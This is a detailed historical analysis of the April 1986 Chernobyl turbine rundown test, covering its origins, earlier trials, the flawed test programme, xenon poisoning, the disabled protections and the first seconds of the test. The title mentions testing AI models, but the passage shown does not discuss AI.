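# The 1986 Chernobyl turbine rundown test: a disaster during a safety experiment, and what it shows about testing AI models

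## Why the test was wanted, and the trials of 1982 to 1985

### The gap before the diesels

After a reactor shuts down, its fuel keeps giving off heat as the fission products decay, at first about 6 per cent of full power. The reactors at Chernobyl were RBMK-1000s, a Soviet type with a graphite moderator and boiling water as the coolant. Each had a thermal power of 3200 MW, so just after a shutdown the pumps still had to circulate enough water to remove nearly 200 MW. The electricity for the pumps normally came from the station's own generators or from the grid, but the station could lose both at once. The designers therefore planned the emergency systems around a "design basis accident" in which a large coolant pipe breaks and the station loses its outside supply at the same time.

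Diesel generators would then take over after a delay. *How it was* (Dyatlov, 1991) describes how the emergency core cooling system (ECCS) would cover that delay. Anatoly Dyatlov was the plant's deputy chief engineer for operations and the senior officer on the night of the accident, for which he served four years in prison. The system had three slow subsystems, which could not run until the diesels started, and three fast ones. Two of the fast ones used compressed gas from cylinders to push water into the core and needed no electricity. The third relied on the electric feedwater pumps, which return condensed steam to the reactor circuit in normal operation. Those pumps needed a source of current between the loss of the grid and the point when the diesels took over.

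That something was the turbine, whose rotor holds a great deal of energy at working speed. When the steam stops, the rotor keeps spinning for a while, and the generator on the same shaft still gives some power. Engineers call this the rundown. Simon Rippon, reporting for the magazine Nuclear News on the Soviet presentation in Vienna in the summer of 1986, noted that several countries already ran feedwater pumps and emergency cooling this way, partly to spare the diesels the wear of a very rapid start. Wilson (1986), the associate director of a university reactor centre in the United States, sent the report to the American regulator.

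In the Soviet Union the proposal came from the institute that designed the reactor. Its history comes mostly from a commission chaired by N. A. Shteynberg, which reported to the Soviet nuclear regulator. The commission's report is Annex I of the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7. It traced the rundown to a letter from the design institute in November 1976. In May of that year the ministry in charge of the reactor had recorded that keeping the fuel within its temperature limits when an accident cuts off the normal cooling water was still an unsolved problem. The rundown is at least a partial solution, but the commission did not say that the letter was a response to the ministry's concern. Designers then included the rundown in the RBMK plants. In a safety report for the Smolensk station, for instance, the feedwater pumps use current from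 the slowing turbine to send water to the damaged half of the circuit.

One of the three fast emergency subsystems depended on the rundown, but unit 4 entered service in December 1983 without a test of it. The commission held that such a test should be done at several power levels in the trials before a unit starts commercial operation, and it described the omission as common to reactors of this series. In this sense, the April 1986 experiment was commissioning work done more than two years late.

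### What the earlier trials found

As the rotor slows, the frequency of the current falls, and the pump motors slow with it. The voltage falls too, and it can fall much faster than the rotor's speed because it also depends on the generator's magnetic field. A regulator maintains that field by feeding current to the field coils (the generator's "excitation"). If the regulator lets the field weaken, the motors drop out while the rotor still has plenty of energy to run them. The engineers therefore had to build a regulator that would keep the voltage up for long enough during the slowdown.

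The plant first tried the test in 1982, on unit 3, under an agreement with an electrical engineering firm, Dontekhenergo. Representatives of the station's general designer took part. The engineers connected one main circulating pump on each side of the reactor to the slowing generator. These large pumps drive water through the core, and each side had four, three for normal running and one in reserve. The current did not meet the requirements for long enough, and the conclusion was that the excitation control needed improving.

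The plant learned in 1982 that the rundown, as built, could not work as intended. This result looks worse than the sources make it sound, because in December 1983 the plant brought another unit, unit 4, into service with an emergency design that assumed the rundown would work.

Trials with a modified rundown unit followed in 1984 and 1985. The commission recorded how the engineers set them up but gave no separate result for either.

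| Year | Reactor | Main pumps on the slowing turbine | ECCS | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1982 | Unit 3 | One on each side | No isolation on record | Current inadequate too soon; regulator needs changes |
| 1984 | Unit 4, according to the report in Wilson's filing | One on each side | Isolated | Voltage fell too fast, according to the same report |
| 1985 | No unit on record | Two on each side | Isolated | Unsatisfactory, on Dyatlov's general description |
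| 1986 | Unit 4 | Two on each side | Isolated | Reactor destroyed |

The reason for another test after 1985 has to be inferred. Dyatlov wrote only that the earlier tests had given unsatisfactory results and that the rundown unit still needed finishing touches. The engineers doubled the number of main pumps in 1985 and planned the same number for 1986, which suggests they had not yet obtained a usable result with the heavier load.

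The accounts also disagree about where the trials took place. Rippon wrote, in the report that Wilson forwarded, that the Vienna meeting heard of earlier tests at unit 4 in 1982 and 1984. The 1982 test cannot have been at unit 4, which did not enter service until the end of 1983. Both Soviet reports in the IAEA volume place it at unit 3, but they are not quite independent, because Annex II, by a working group under A. A. Abagyan, describes the trials' history in nearly the same words as Annex I. The location of the 1984 test cannot be checked in the same way.

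There is also disagreement about why the main circulating pumps were part of the experiment. Western experts in Vienna were surprised that the Soviet engineers seemed to want to run these pumps from the turbine, because the pumps had flywheels that already kept them turning until natural circulation could take over. According to Rippon, the arrangement was for convenience. Four pumps on the grid would cool the reactor during the test, so that the crew could repeat it quickly, and the other four would disconnect from the generator when the steam valves closed, leaving only the feedwater pumps powered by the rundown.

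The later evidence goes against the second half of his claim. According to the Shteynberg commission, the designers had proposed the rundown for the main circulating pumps as well as the feedwater pumps, and all four programmes connected some of the circulating pumps. The 1986 recordings show the four pumps running on the failing supply for more than half a minute, and the engineers wanted to measure these pumps as part of the test. It is fair to ask whether the plant needed them on that supply, given the flywheels, but neither Soviet report addresses this.

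### The programme of 1986

The plant scheduled the fourth attempt for the end of April 1986, when unit 4 was to shut down for maintenance. Valery Legasov, who led the Soviet delegation in Vienna, pointed out that the next such shutdown was more than a year away. During the shutdown, the crew would take some routine measurements, including turbine vibration measurements, which had a separate programme, and then do the rundown test last.

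The plan was for the operators to bring the reactor down to a thermal power of 700 MW (the report in Wilson's filing gives a range of 700 to 1000 MW), between a fifth and a third of full power. One of the unit's two turbines, No. 7, would be off. Turbine No. 8 would power four main circulating pumps, two on each side, along with feedwater pumps, and the grid would power the other four main pumps. Eight main pumps would run instead of the usual six because clause 2.12 of the programme had the crew start an extra pump on each side to cool the reactor during the test. The operators would then cut the steam to turbine No. 8 and record how well its generator kept the pumps going as it slowed.

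Because no pipe would actually break during the test, the engineers fitted a special button to imitate the signal of a design basis accident. Pressing it would also start one of the diesel generators, with its step-by-step loading, and switch in the rundown unit under test. The crew were to press it as the turbine's steam valves closed.

A false accident signal could also trigger the real emergency cooling, so clause 2.15 required staff to close the hand-operated valves of the ECCS beforehand to keep its water out of the reactor circuit. This step was in the written programme, as it had been in 1984 and 1985, and the plant's chief engineer had approved it, although popular accounts tend to list it first among the reckless acts of the night.

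Whether isolating the ECCS broke a rule depends on which document is applied. The Shteynberg commission counted it as a violation because one section of the operating procedures required the ECCS to be ready whenever the circuit was hot, but the commission also cited a separate document that allowed the chief engineer to switch off the system's automatic start. INSAG concluded that the isolation was permissible. Both found that it had no effect on the accident. INSAG did object that the system stayed isolated for about eleven hours during an unplanned hold at half power, requested by a grid controller, and that nobody seems to have been concerned.

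Under the programme, the engineers installed an oscilloscope system that accurately recorded the generator, a main circulating pump, a feedwater pump and the two electrical sections that fed the pumps. The system shared no common clock with the station computer that logged the reactor, and much of that computer's capacity was also used to record the rundown. These choices were sensible for an experiment on a voltage regulator, but they meant that the experimenters treated the reactor simply as the source of steam.

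### How it passed as an electrical test

The record is clearer about who approved the programme than who wrote it. The Shteynberg commission catalogued it as a document of the Chernobyl plant and, in its verdict, referred to the "programme developers" without naming them. The chief engineer gave the approval required to isolate the ECCS. Dontekhenergo had a large part in the programme, though how large is uncertain. A member of the Soviet delegation told reporters in Vienna that this firm had asked for the tests. The officer in charge of the experiment was an electrical engineer and, according to the report in Wilson's filing, not a reactor specialist.

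The delegate's answer makes it sound as if the test was done for an outside contractor. That does not fit well with the 1976 letter or the gap in unit 4's commissioning. The firm may well have asked for this particular trial or its date, but the need for a trial came from the reactor's own safety case.

Still, the plant had understandable reasons for treating the test as an electrical matter. The new component was a regulator in a generator, an electrical firm worked on it, and the quantities of interest were voltages and currents. The commission disagreed, because the test changed the power supply to equipment that the reactor's cooling depended on and involved interfering with the protection and interlock systems. The commission would have classed it as a complex test of the whole unit, to be submitted for approval to the station's general designer, the reactor's chief designer, the scientific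 manager (the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow) and the nuclear regulator.

The two sets of national rules then in force, the nuclear safety regulations of 1974 and the general safety provisions of 1982, did not require a plant's managers to seek such approval. The managers who signed off the programme without sending it to Moscow therefore did not break these rules.

In Annex II, however, Abagyan's working group quoted the plant's operating procedures, which required the management to clear modifications to the reactor's design components and systems with the designers and the scientific manager. Any change with implications for nuclear safety had to go to the regulator as well. The group placed this directly after its remark that the test was not purely electrical. The placement clearly suggests that the plant broke the rule, but the group did not say so.

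It is hard to say whether the plant had broken the rule, which depended on a judgement about whether a change had implications for nuclear safety. By filing the test as electrical, the plant had in effect already judged that it had none. The suggestion that the plant had broken the rule came from a working group whose six members included the directors of the design institute and the Kurchatov Institute, two of the bodies that, on this reading, the plant should have consulted.

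INSAG thought that independent review, proper safety analysis and formal approval of changes would have gone a long way towards preventing the accident. Consulting the designers might have helped, because they had knowledge that the plant lacked. Experiments at another RBMK station in 1983 had shown that fully withdrawn control rods could add reactivity at the bottom of the core as they began to move back in. Early in 1984, the design institute had written to the RBMK plants that it intended to limit how many rods could be fully withdrawn.

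But a review might not have recognised the danger. The limit never came into force, and INSAG itself reported a widespread view that the dangerous conditions would never arise. A reviewer who shared that view would have found nothing to challenge it in a programme for a test at 700 MW. The regulator had existed for only three years and, according to the commission, belonged to the same state authorities that built the plants. A review in 1986 would probably have produced at most a few written limits, such as a minimum power for the test or a minimum number of rods in the core, though these might have been enough to prevent the accident.

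### The quarrel over the programme's quality

The Soviet report to the Vienna meeting in August 1986 called the quality of the programme poor and said its safety section had been "drafted in a purely formal way". According to the magazine account that Wilson enclosed, the section required the permission of the plant's shift foreman for all switching operations, told staff to follow plant instructions in an emergency, and required the officer in charge to inform the security officer on duty before starting. The programme provided for essentially no additional safety measures, although it had the crew isolate the ECCS.

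Five years later the Shteynberg commission was much milder. It found the documentation "not entirely satisfactory" by the standards of the time, chiefly in its safety measures. But its main finding was that "there is nothing wrong with the programme itself", since the idea was to reproduce the design conditions as realistically as possible. The commission considered the programme and the operating documents together a sufficient basis for testing safely. It attributed the fault to what the programme's writers did not know about how an RBMK would behave under the conditions they had planned. Abagyan's group, working from almost the same text, left out this defence and called the programme unsatisfactory, primarily in its safety measures.

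Dyatlov was not a neutral party, but he conceded more than one might expect. He wrote that the safety section "did look blank", but argued that the same programme listed the precautions elsewhere, as preparatory work, and that the staff had carried them out in advance. He also denied that the experiment called for any unusual state of the reactor, because crews often ran all eight pumps after repairs. He agreed with a German critic that rules permitting isolation of the ECCS invited error, and he favoured banning it outright.

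The dispute is therefore only about how much the emptiness of the safety section matters. Dyatlov's point holds for the electrical side of the experiment. Running four pumps from the grid and keeping the rest of the unit's equipment on the reserve supply were real precautions against the generator giving out, but they did nothing to protect against the reactor behaving unexpectedly. For that, the section referred staff to the ordinary plant instructions. The commission defended this approach, but its own findings weaken the defence. Elsewhere in the same report, it called the operating documentation poor and contradictory. It found no lower limit on power in any of the instructions, and no warning to operators that the emergency shutdown itself depended on how many rods were in the core. Such documents seem an insufficient basis for anything out of the ordinary.

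The commission's stronger argument is that engineers had run this kind of test three times without damaging a reactor, once with the same four pumps on the turbine and twice with the ECCS isolated. It added that the accident might not have happened if the crew had held the planned 700 MW in 1986, though it admitted that nobody had done the calculations to check. If the commission is right, the reactor could have survived the programme as written, and the trouble began when the crew departed from it and started the test at 200 MW.

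Even as written, the programme was not harmless. Both Soviet reports noted that it called for a higher flow of water than normal, with the water entering the core just below boiling point, and that this directly affected the scale of the accident. But the commission was inconsistent on this, and later in its report judged that the eight pumps had, if anything, hindered the runaway, and that low power was the main reason for the dangerous state of the coolant. Dyatlov rejected the claim about boiling, saying it was true of the pump inlets but not the core.

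By all accounts, the programme did not say what to do if the reactor could not reach the test conditions. It listed 700 MW as a test condition but did not mark it as a safety limit, and no plant rule made it one. INSAG held in 1992 that when a test at a nuclear plant cannot go ahead as planned, it should stop while the staff work through a procedure, prepared beforehand, for judging any change. The programme's safety section, as the Soviet delegation described it in Vienna, allowed such a change with the shift foreman's permission.

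## How the reactor became unstable, 25 and 26 April 1986

The crew of unit 4 started to reduce power at 01:06 on 25 April, about 24 hours before the test. The chronologies in the IAEA volume draw on the operating log and the plant computer. One quantity in them, the operating reactivity margin, shows most of how the reactor became unstable.

Reactivity measures how far a chain reaction is from exact balance. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. Operators keep it at zero with control rods, which absorb neutrons. Some rods are normally only partly inserted in the core, as a reserve that operators can pull out if something else begins to absorb neutrons. The margin is the size of this reserve, counted in equivalent standard rods. Unit 4 had 211 rods, and its margin at 01:06 was 31.

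Under the operating procedures, a margin of 26 to 30 was normal for steady running at full power. Below 26 the crew needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and at 15 they had to shut the reactor down immediately. According to Dyatlov, these limits were introduced after an accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975, and staff at every RBMK station thought they were meant to keep the power evenly spread through the core.

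### The margin at half power

By 03:47 the reactor was at 1600 MW, half its full power. From 04:13 to 12:36 the crew held it at about 1500 MW for planned measurements of the control system and the vibration of the two turbines. Meanwhile the reactivity margin dropped steeply. The computer's figure for 07:10 was 13.2 rods, which, taken at face value, required the crew to shut down the reactor. They kept it running, disconnected turbine No. 7 at 13:05, and closed the valves of the emergency core cooling system at 14:00 for the test.

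The controller of the Kiev grid then asked the plant to postpone further power reduction. According to Dyatlov, this was because another power station was late in starting up. The reactor stayed at half power for another nine hours. Its margin was 16.8 rods at 15:20 and 26 at 23:10, when the crew resumed reducing power.

The calculated margin of 13.2 is doubtful because the program left out the 12 rods of the automatic regulators, as the reactor control engineer noted in the log. Dyatlov argued that these rods were partly in the core and brought the true margin to at least 15. Malík, whose slides collect log entries and witnesses' statements without references, puts the true margin at about 18, but he also says the missing rods added "at least 2", which would bring it to only about 15.

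The Shteynberg commission knew of the omission and noted that no instruction covered an unreliable calculation. It still counted the period from about 07:00 to 13:30 as a violation, and assumed that the staff had committed it deliberately. This seems harsh, because the true figure may have been above or below the limit, although a cautious crew might have shut down the reactor because it could not trust the reading. The commission added that the episode neither caused the accident nor affected its consequences.

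### Why the margin fell and came back

Xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons extremely strongly, caused the fall. Most of it comes from iodine-135, a fission product that decays into xenon over several hours. Xenon disappears partly by its own decay and partly by capturing neutrons, which turns it into an isotope that absorbs few of them. When operators cut the power, xenon immediately captures fewer neutrons, but the iodine already in the fuel keeps decaying into xenon. The xenon builds up, which engineers call xenon poisoning, and the operators have to withdraw control rods to keep the reactor running. Once the surplus iodine has decayed, the xenon declines and the rods can go back in.

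A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Let p be the power as a fraction of full power, I and X the amounts of iodine and xenon, and F the rate at which fission makes iodine at full power. Then:

dI/dt = F·p − λ_I·I

dX/dt = λ_I·I − (λ_X + b·p)·X

The decay constants λ_I = 0.1055 and λ_X = 0.0758 per hour correspond to the textbook half-lives of iodine-135 and xenon-135, 6.6 and 9.1 hours. The rate of neutron capture at full power, b, is the least certain input, but four times λ_X is a reasonable estimate for average conditions in an RBMK core. The calculation treats the core as a single point, ignores the few per cent of xenon that fission makes directly, and replaces the gradual power reduction on 25 April with a single step to half power at 02:30.

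In a steady state, X = F·p / (λ_X + b·p), which is F/(5λ_X) at full power and F/(6λ_X) at half power. A reactor that stays at half power for long enough therefore ends up with a sixth less xenon than it had at full power. On the way it passes through a peak. With X as a multiple of its full-power level and t in hours after the step:

X = 0.83 + 1.55·e^(−0.1055t) − 1.39·e^(−0.2275t)

Xenon peaks after 5.4 hours, shortly before 08:00, at 31 per cent above its full-power level. The lowest margin recorded at half power was at 07:10. If the capture rate were three or five times λ_X instead of four, the peak would be 24 or 36 per cent above the full-power level, but the xenon at 23:10 would still be within 3 per cent of that level.

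| Time | Thermal power | Margin in rods | Calculated xenon (full power = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 01:06, 25 April | Full | 31 | 100 |
| 07:10 | 1500 MW | 13.2, without the automatic rods | 130 |
| 15:20 | About half | 16.8 | 116 |
| 23:10 | About half | 26 | 100 |
| 00:00, 26 April | 760 MW | 24, according to Dyatlov | 101 |
| 01:22:30 | 200 MW | 8, calculated after the accident | 112 |

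The calculation roughly matches the recorded margin, reproducing the fall, its timing and most of the recovery. At 23:10 the calculated xenon is back at its starting level, but the margin is five rods below its starting value. Cooler graphite probably explains the difference, because an RBMK loses reactivity as its graphite cools. At 15:20 the recorded margin is also lower than expected from the xenon alone.

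### Did the delay poison the reactor?

Xenon in the core was already declining when the grid controller asked the plant to keep the reactor at half power. The margin had reached its recorded low almost seven hours earlier, during measurements that the plant had planned anyway, and it rose from 16.8 to 26 rods during the wait. Abagyan's working group, which simulated the whole day with a one-dimensional model of the core, also found that the margin was almost back at its initial value by 22:00. The common explanation that xenon built up during the wait and left the night crew with a poisoned core is therefore not supported by the record.

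Without the delay, the crew would have begun the final reduction at about 14:00. By the calculation above, the core then held 19 per cent more xenon than at full power, and more iodine that had yet to decay into xenon than it did at 23:10. An afternoon test would have started with a margin close to the 15-rod limit. The delay therefore helped with xenon, although a margin that low might have forced the crew to shut down the reactor and abandon the test.

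INSAG, the IAEA's nuclear safety advisory group, partly blamed the earlier period at half power for the conditions that kept the crew from reaching the planned power. This is partly right, since the reactivity margin was five rods lower at 23:10 than at the start, but the reactor lost far more of its margin after 23:10.

The delay also moved the test to the night, and a new shift under Alexander Akimov took over the unit at midnight, when the power reduction was already under way. Malík adds that between 20:00 and 21:00 the chief engineer told the staff not to begin the test until Dyatlov was there.

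### The fall to 30 MW

The reactor was at 760 MW at midnight and 720 MW at 00:05, within the planned range, and the reduction continued. At 00:28, at about 500 MW, the reactor control engineer, Leonid Toptunov, transferred control from the local regulators, which use detectors inside the core and work only above about 10 per cent of full power, to the global regulators, which use detectors outside the core. During the transfer the thermal power fell to about 30 MW, and the neutron power recorder showed zero for about five minutes.

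The Shteynberg commission reconstructed the event from Toptunov's log entry and the computer record. The local regulator switched off for an unknown reason, perhaps a disturbance in the feedwater flow or the steam pressure. Global regulator No. 1 switched on and raised its rods to their limit. Regulator No. 2 should have taken over, but the imbalance in its measuring circuit was too large for it to engage. With no regulator in control, xenon reduced the power. Toptunov probably used a fast-reduction button to lower the regulators' set power until it was close enough to the falling power for regulator No. 1 to engage, and then began to raise the power again.

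The commission did not settle whether this was the engineer's mistake. In its account of the causes, it wrote that he had failed to remove the imbalance fast enough and had allowed the power to fall. In its review of the staff's actions, it said it had too little information to judge. INSAG accepted the review's conclusion and withdrew its 1986 verdict of operator error. Dyatlov told INSAG that the system had not been working properly, and wrote in an article that such drops were "not a rare event".

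Whether the crew were then allowed to raise the power depended on how the procedures defined a shutdown. The procedures treated a drop to no lower than the "minimum controllable" level as a partial reduction, after which the crew could raise the power again. A short-term shutdown was a reduction "to zero", but the procedures didn't specify whether this meant neutron power, which had fallen to zero, or thermal power, which had not.

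Whether the crew was allowed to raise the power again depended on whether the drop counted as a shutdown. After a short shutdown from less than half power, they could raise it only if the margin beforehand had been at least 30 rods. At midnight it had been 24, so if the drop was a shutdown, raising the power was forbidden. Dyatlov held that it was a partial reduction, and that the distinction was irrelevant because the unit could not measure thermal power directly. The commission declined to decide, but it concluded that the drop and the rise after it were largely responsible for the accident's consequences.

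### Back to 200 MW

Toptunov raised the power by withdrawing rods. According to Malík, it had reached about 160 MW by 00:42, when the margin was 19.7 rods. By about 01:00 the reactor was steady at 200 MW, a sixteenth of full power, and the crew did not get it any higher.

The commission attributed the withdrawal of the rods to xenon. NEI Magazine, a nuclear industry trade journal, also lists less steam in the core and cooler graphite as causes. Steam affects reactivity through the void coefficient, which is the change in reactivity when more of the cooling water turns to steam. In an RBMK with well-used fuel it is positive, so extra steam adds reactivity and a loss of steam removes it.

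The xenon calculation suggests that these other causes were at least as important. From 23:10 to 01:22:30 the calculated xenon rises by about 12 per cent of its full-power level. In the morning, a rise of 30 per cent had accompanied a loss of 18 rods from the margin, or about 13 if cooler graphite accounts for the other five. At that rate, the night's xenon would account for a loss of five to seven rods, but the recorded margin fell by 18. The gap is large, but it is not proof, because the calculation treats the core as a point. In the real core, the xenon was spread unevenly and a rod's effect depended on the neutrons around it.

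At 01:03 and 01:07 the crew switched on the seventh and eighth main circulating pumps, as the programme required. The greater flow left even less steam in the core, so the crew had to withdraw more rods. Some of the pumps ran at up to 7500 m³ an hour, which violated the procedures. At such low feedwater flow the limit was 7000, to keep steam bubbles from forming in the pumps. Studies after the accident found that the pumps had nevertheless kept working normally.

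Changes in the feedwater flow disturbed the reactor further. At 01:06 the crew raised the flow to between 1200 and 1400 tonnes an hour to restore the water level in the steam drums, where steam separates from the circulating water. At 01:09 they cut it to 90 tonnes an hour on one side of the reactor and 180 on the other. Feedwater is cooler than the rest of the water returning to the core, so the mixture at the pumps warmed to 280.8 °C on one side and 283.2 °C on the other. Water normally enters the core at 270 °C and leaves it at 284 °C. According to one of the studies that the commission used, the water entering the core was by then about 3 °C below boiling.

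At that point three conditions reinforced one another. The water was so close to boiling that a small rise in power could produce steam low in the core. At low power, a given rise in power adds a far greater volume of steam than it does near full power. And with so few rods in the core, the void coefficient was larger than usual. In normal running, a rise in power tends to correct itself because other effects, such as hotter fuel absorbing more neutrons, outweigh the effect of the steam. In Unit 4 the steam now had the larger effect, so a rise in power would cause a further rise.

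An RBMK core is 7 m high and 11.8 m across, so large that distant parts influence each other only weakly. Because xenon was also concentrated in the middle, the chain reactions in the upper and lower halves were running almost independently, and the power had two peaks, the larger one near the top. Nearly all the control rods were fully withdrawn, so they could not reduce the power quickly. From that position they could also add reactivity at the bottom of the core as they started to move in, as the 1983 experiments had shown.

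### The protections that the crew switched off

The Soviet account in Vienna emphasized the protections that the crew had disabled. The table lists the four changes and what the later reviews concluded about them.

| Protection | What the crew did | Authority | Against the rules? | Effect on the accident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency core cooling (ECCS) | Closed the hand valves at 14:00 on 25 April | Test programme, approved by the chief engineer | Yes for the commission, no for INSAG | None, according to both |
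| Reactor shutdown when both turbines stop | Blocked it at 00:43 | Plant's switching procedures, for a turbine load below 100 MW of electricity | No | None that would have saved the reactor |
| Reactor shutdown on low water in the steam drums | Left the setting at −1100 mm instead of moving it to −600 mm as the power fell | None | Yes, though INSAG called the breach technical | None, according to both |
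| Turbine stop on low steam pressure | Lowered the setting from 55 to 50 kgf/cm² at 00:36 | Switching procedures, which left the choice to the staff | No | None |

In 1986 INSAG gave the most weight to the two-turbine trip, which it wrote would have saved the reactor. By 1992 it thought the trip might well have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier, when the turbine stopped, because it would have sent the same rods into the same core. Dyatlov put the difference at 36 seconds. INSAG had also believed that the crew blocked the trip at 01:23:04, just as the test began, which made it look like a last reckless step. The crew had in fact blocked it about 40 minutes earlier, while preparing to run the turbine without load, and the rules required this at that power.

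The crew did this because the reactor was producing so little steam that the steam pressure was falling, and the shift foreman wanted to be able to cut the steam to the turbine without shutting down the reactor. He lowered the pressure setting for the same reason. The protection tied to that setting stops the turbine, not the reactor, so the Soviet claim that the staff had turned off every protection based on pressure and water level was wrong. The trips for excessive power, too fast a rise in power and high steam pressure were still in force.

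The crew did not move the water-level setting as the rules required. Abagyan's group listed six times between 00:34 and 01:19 at which the level was beyond the −600 mm point, so with the required setting the reactor would have shut down automatically at 00:34, six minutes after the fall in power. INSAG and the commission both found that the omission made no difference. The commission suspected that from about 00:30 a shutdown would have damaged the core anyway, but it wanted further studies to confirm this. Malík's figure of 19.7 rods at 00:42, if it is right, suggests that a good many rods were still in the core. An automatic shutdown at 00:34 might have prevented the accident without damaging the core, though nobody seems to have calculated whether it would.

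### The decision to go on at 200 MW

The power was below the planned 700 MW for two reasons, and the accounts conflict on both. Someone let the reduction continue past 700 MW before the power fell at 00:28, and someone then chose to run the test at 200 MW.

Malík reports that Yuri Tregub, foreman of the previous shift, and Rogozhkin, the shift supervisor for the whole station, both said that Dyatlov had ordered the reduction to 200 MW and that Akimov had protested. Dyatlov denied it and believed that Rogozhkin had given the order. In his article, Dyatlov wrote only that the reduction began "apparently" after a disagreement between the foreman of the unit and the foreman of the plant. He also claimed that he left the control room shortly after midnight and returned at 00:35, when the operators were already raising the power, but Tregub remembered Dyatlov standing next to him when the power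 fell.

Dyatlov said that Akimov asked to stay at 200 MW and not go up to 700. Akimov and Toptunov died of radiation injuries within weeks of the accident, so neither could answer him. The surviving witnesses had reason to protect themselves, and their versions cannot be checked against the instruments, which did not record who gave an order. As the senior officer on the unit, Dyatlov very likely knew the power level and accepted it, since he defended the decision in print.

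He argued in his defence that 200 MW was enough for the test, that the job should have taken about half an hour, and that no rule forbade running at that power. He was right about the rules, although the Soviet experts had told INSAG the opposite in 1986. The commission pointed out that the procedures required the crew to bring the reactor down to between 200 and 300 MW after certain automatic power reductions, and set no limit on how long it could stay there. It reasoned that after an automatic reduction from full power with a normal margin of 26 rods, the margin could be below 15 about an hour later. Shutting down in that state could have caused the same accident without any mistake by the crew.

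The commission held that the staff could not be blamed for running below 700 MW. INSAG, however, wrote that the staff "did not stop and think". It considered their change to the test among their worst acts because they made it on the spot, without approval, when they knew the reactor was far from the planned condition.

The two verdicts are compatible, because the commission asked whether a rule existed, while INSAG asked whether the conduct was sound. INSAG's criticism seems more important for a test. The crew were at 200 MW because they could not raise the power further, not because that level suited the experiment. When a reactor is hard to return to its planned state, the operators have reason to find out why. Still, stopping might not have helped. Dyatlov pointed out that abandoning the test meant pressing the emergency shutdown button, as the crew did in the end, and this would still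 have caused the explosion if the core was already in its final state.

### What the crew could not know

The crew did break one rule, the 15-rod limit. INSAG found that they had fallen below it by 01:00. Dyatlov conceded that the staff had made a mistake in overlooking it, but he blamed the instruments, and the other sources largely support him.

No gauge in the control room showed the margin. A computer about 50 m from the control desk calculated it from about 4000 inputs. One measurement took about five minutes according to Dyatlov and 10 to 15 according to INSAG, and both thought the system suited to steady running, not to a reactor whose state was changing. The part of the computer system that logged the plant's condition restarted three times in the last hour. The operator could work out the margin himself by reading the depth of each rod from its indicator, correcting the readings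 and adding them up, but at low power he might already be making as many as 1000 control movements an hour.

The operator also could not see how power was distributed through the core. Below 10 per cent of full power he depended on detectors outside the core, all at its mid-height, which could not show that the power had split into an upper and a lower peak. Crews were used to starting up clean reactors at low power, but had little or no experience of doing so with xenon spread unevenly through the core.

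Their information about the reactor's behaviour was misleading too. The last measurement at the plant, taken near full power, had correctly given a negative power coefficient there, meaning that a rise in power would reduce reactivity. Dyatlov argued that an operator would therefore have expected the margin to grow as the power came down, whereas at low power the coefficient was positive and the margin shrank.

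INSAG thought the operator probably knew that the growing xenon was reducing the reactivity margin. But he did not know that a low margin also put the emergency shutdown at risk, because his instructions did not mention it. INSAG was more critical of how the crew used the control rods, and held that any responsible crew should know by second nature not to run a reactor with nearly all of them withdrawn. The commission replied, in effect, that operators were entitled to expect the shutdown system to work in any state of the reactor.

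At 01:22:30 the plant computer copied the reactor's parameters to magnetic tape without calculating the margin. Engineers at the Smolensk plant calculated it from the tape after the accident and got 8 rods. Abagyan's group got 6 to 8 using the measured distribution of power over the height of the core, and 1.9 using the standard distribution. This spread in results from the same tape shows how poorly the margin was defined in such a core. Dyatlov used the uncertainty to question whether the margin had been below 15 rods, but no published calculation supports him.

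## The 45 seconds of the test

At 01:23:04 the crew closed the emergency stop valves of turbine No. 8 and the test began, 34 seconds after the computer had copied the reactor's parameters to tape. At 01:23:49 an alarm signalled rising pressure in the space around the core, which meant at least one fuel channel had burst. The times come mainly from a diagnostic program on the station computer, and the IAEA volume gives them in two chronologies that agree on nearly everything. The program scanned several hundred signals, at best about once a second. It did not record the reactor's power or reactivity, and it tracked only nine of the 211 control rods, so analysts have had to calculate how the power changed in the last seconds.

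| Time | Recorded event | Depth of the shutdown rods (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 01:23:04 | Valves cut off the steam to turbine No. 8, and four main pumps begin to slow with it | Nearly all fully out |
| 01:23:10 | Crew press the button that imitates an accident signal | Same |
| 01:23:40 | Emergency shutdown signal; rods start down | 0 m |
| 01:23:43 | Alarms for power above 530 MW and for too fast a rise | 1.2 m |
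| 01:23:46 | The four slowing pumps lose their supply, in two pairs half a second apart | 2.3 m |
| 01:23:47 | Flow in the other four pumps drops by 40 per cent; pressure and water level in the steam drums jump | 2.7 m |
| 01:23:48 | Flow in those four pumps recovers; steam pressure reaches 75 kgf/cm² on one side of the reactor and 88 on the other | 3.1 m |
| 01:23:49 | Alarm for a burst fuel channel; the rod drives lose power | 3.5 m |

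The depths assume that the rods started from the top at 01:23:40 and moved at a constant speed.

### The first 36 seconds

As the turbine slowed, the four pumps it powered delivered less water, while the four on the grid delivered slightly more. After 35 seconds the total flow was 10 to 15 per cent lower. This made more of the water boil, which added reactivity because the void coefficient was positive. Steam pressure was also rising because the turbine no longer took steam, and the higher pressure offset a small part of this effect by limiting the boiling.

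Soviet and American teams modelled this stage, and their results matched the recorded values well. Both found that the added reactivity was negligible and that rods could have cancelled it by moving no more than 1.4 m into the core. A reply to INSAG-7 in Nuclear Engineering International gives figures. Its author is evidently Dyatlov, since he describes drawing up the test programme and deciding to stay at 200 MW. He cited a Kurchatov Institute calculation in which the slowing pumps added 0.024 per cent of reactivity, about a hundredth of the 2.5 to 3 per cent he gave for losing all the cooling water. He allowed that the real rate of change could have been several times greater, but that would still be small.

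The computer record also supports this. Until 01:23:30 it shows a signal that, according to the Shteynberg commission, ruled out any movement of the automatic rods into the core. If power had been rising, the regulator would have driven them in. The signal stopped ten seconds before the shutdown, so the regulator may then have begun inserting the rods. The commission found no hidden runaway in this period and nothing that required the crew or the automatic protections to intervene.

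### How the shutdown rods added reactivity

At 01:23:40 the reactor control engineer pressed the emergency shutdown button, AZ-5 (EPS-5 in the IAEA's English texts), which drives all the control and safety rods into the core.

Most of these rods entered from above, through channels with their own cooling water. Each had an upper part that absorbed neutrons, linked to a graphite displacer below it. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water. The displacer kept water out of the channel when the absorber was withdrawn, so moving the rod in or out had more effect.

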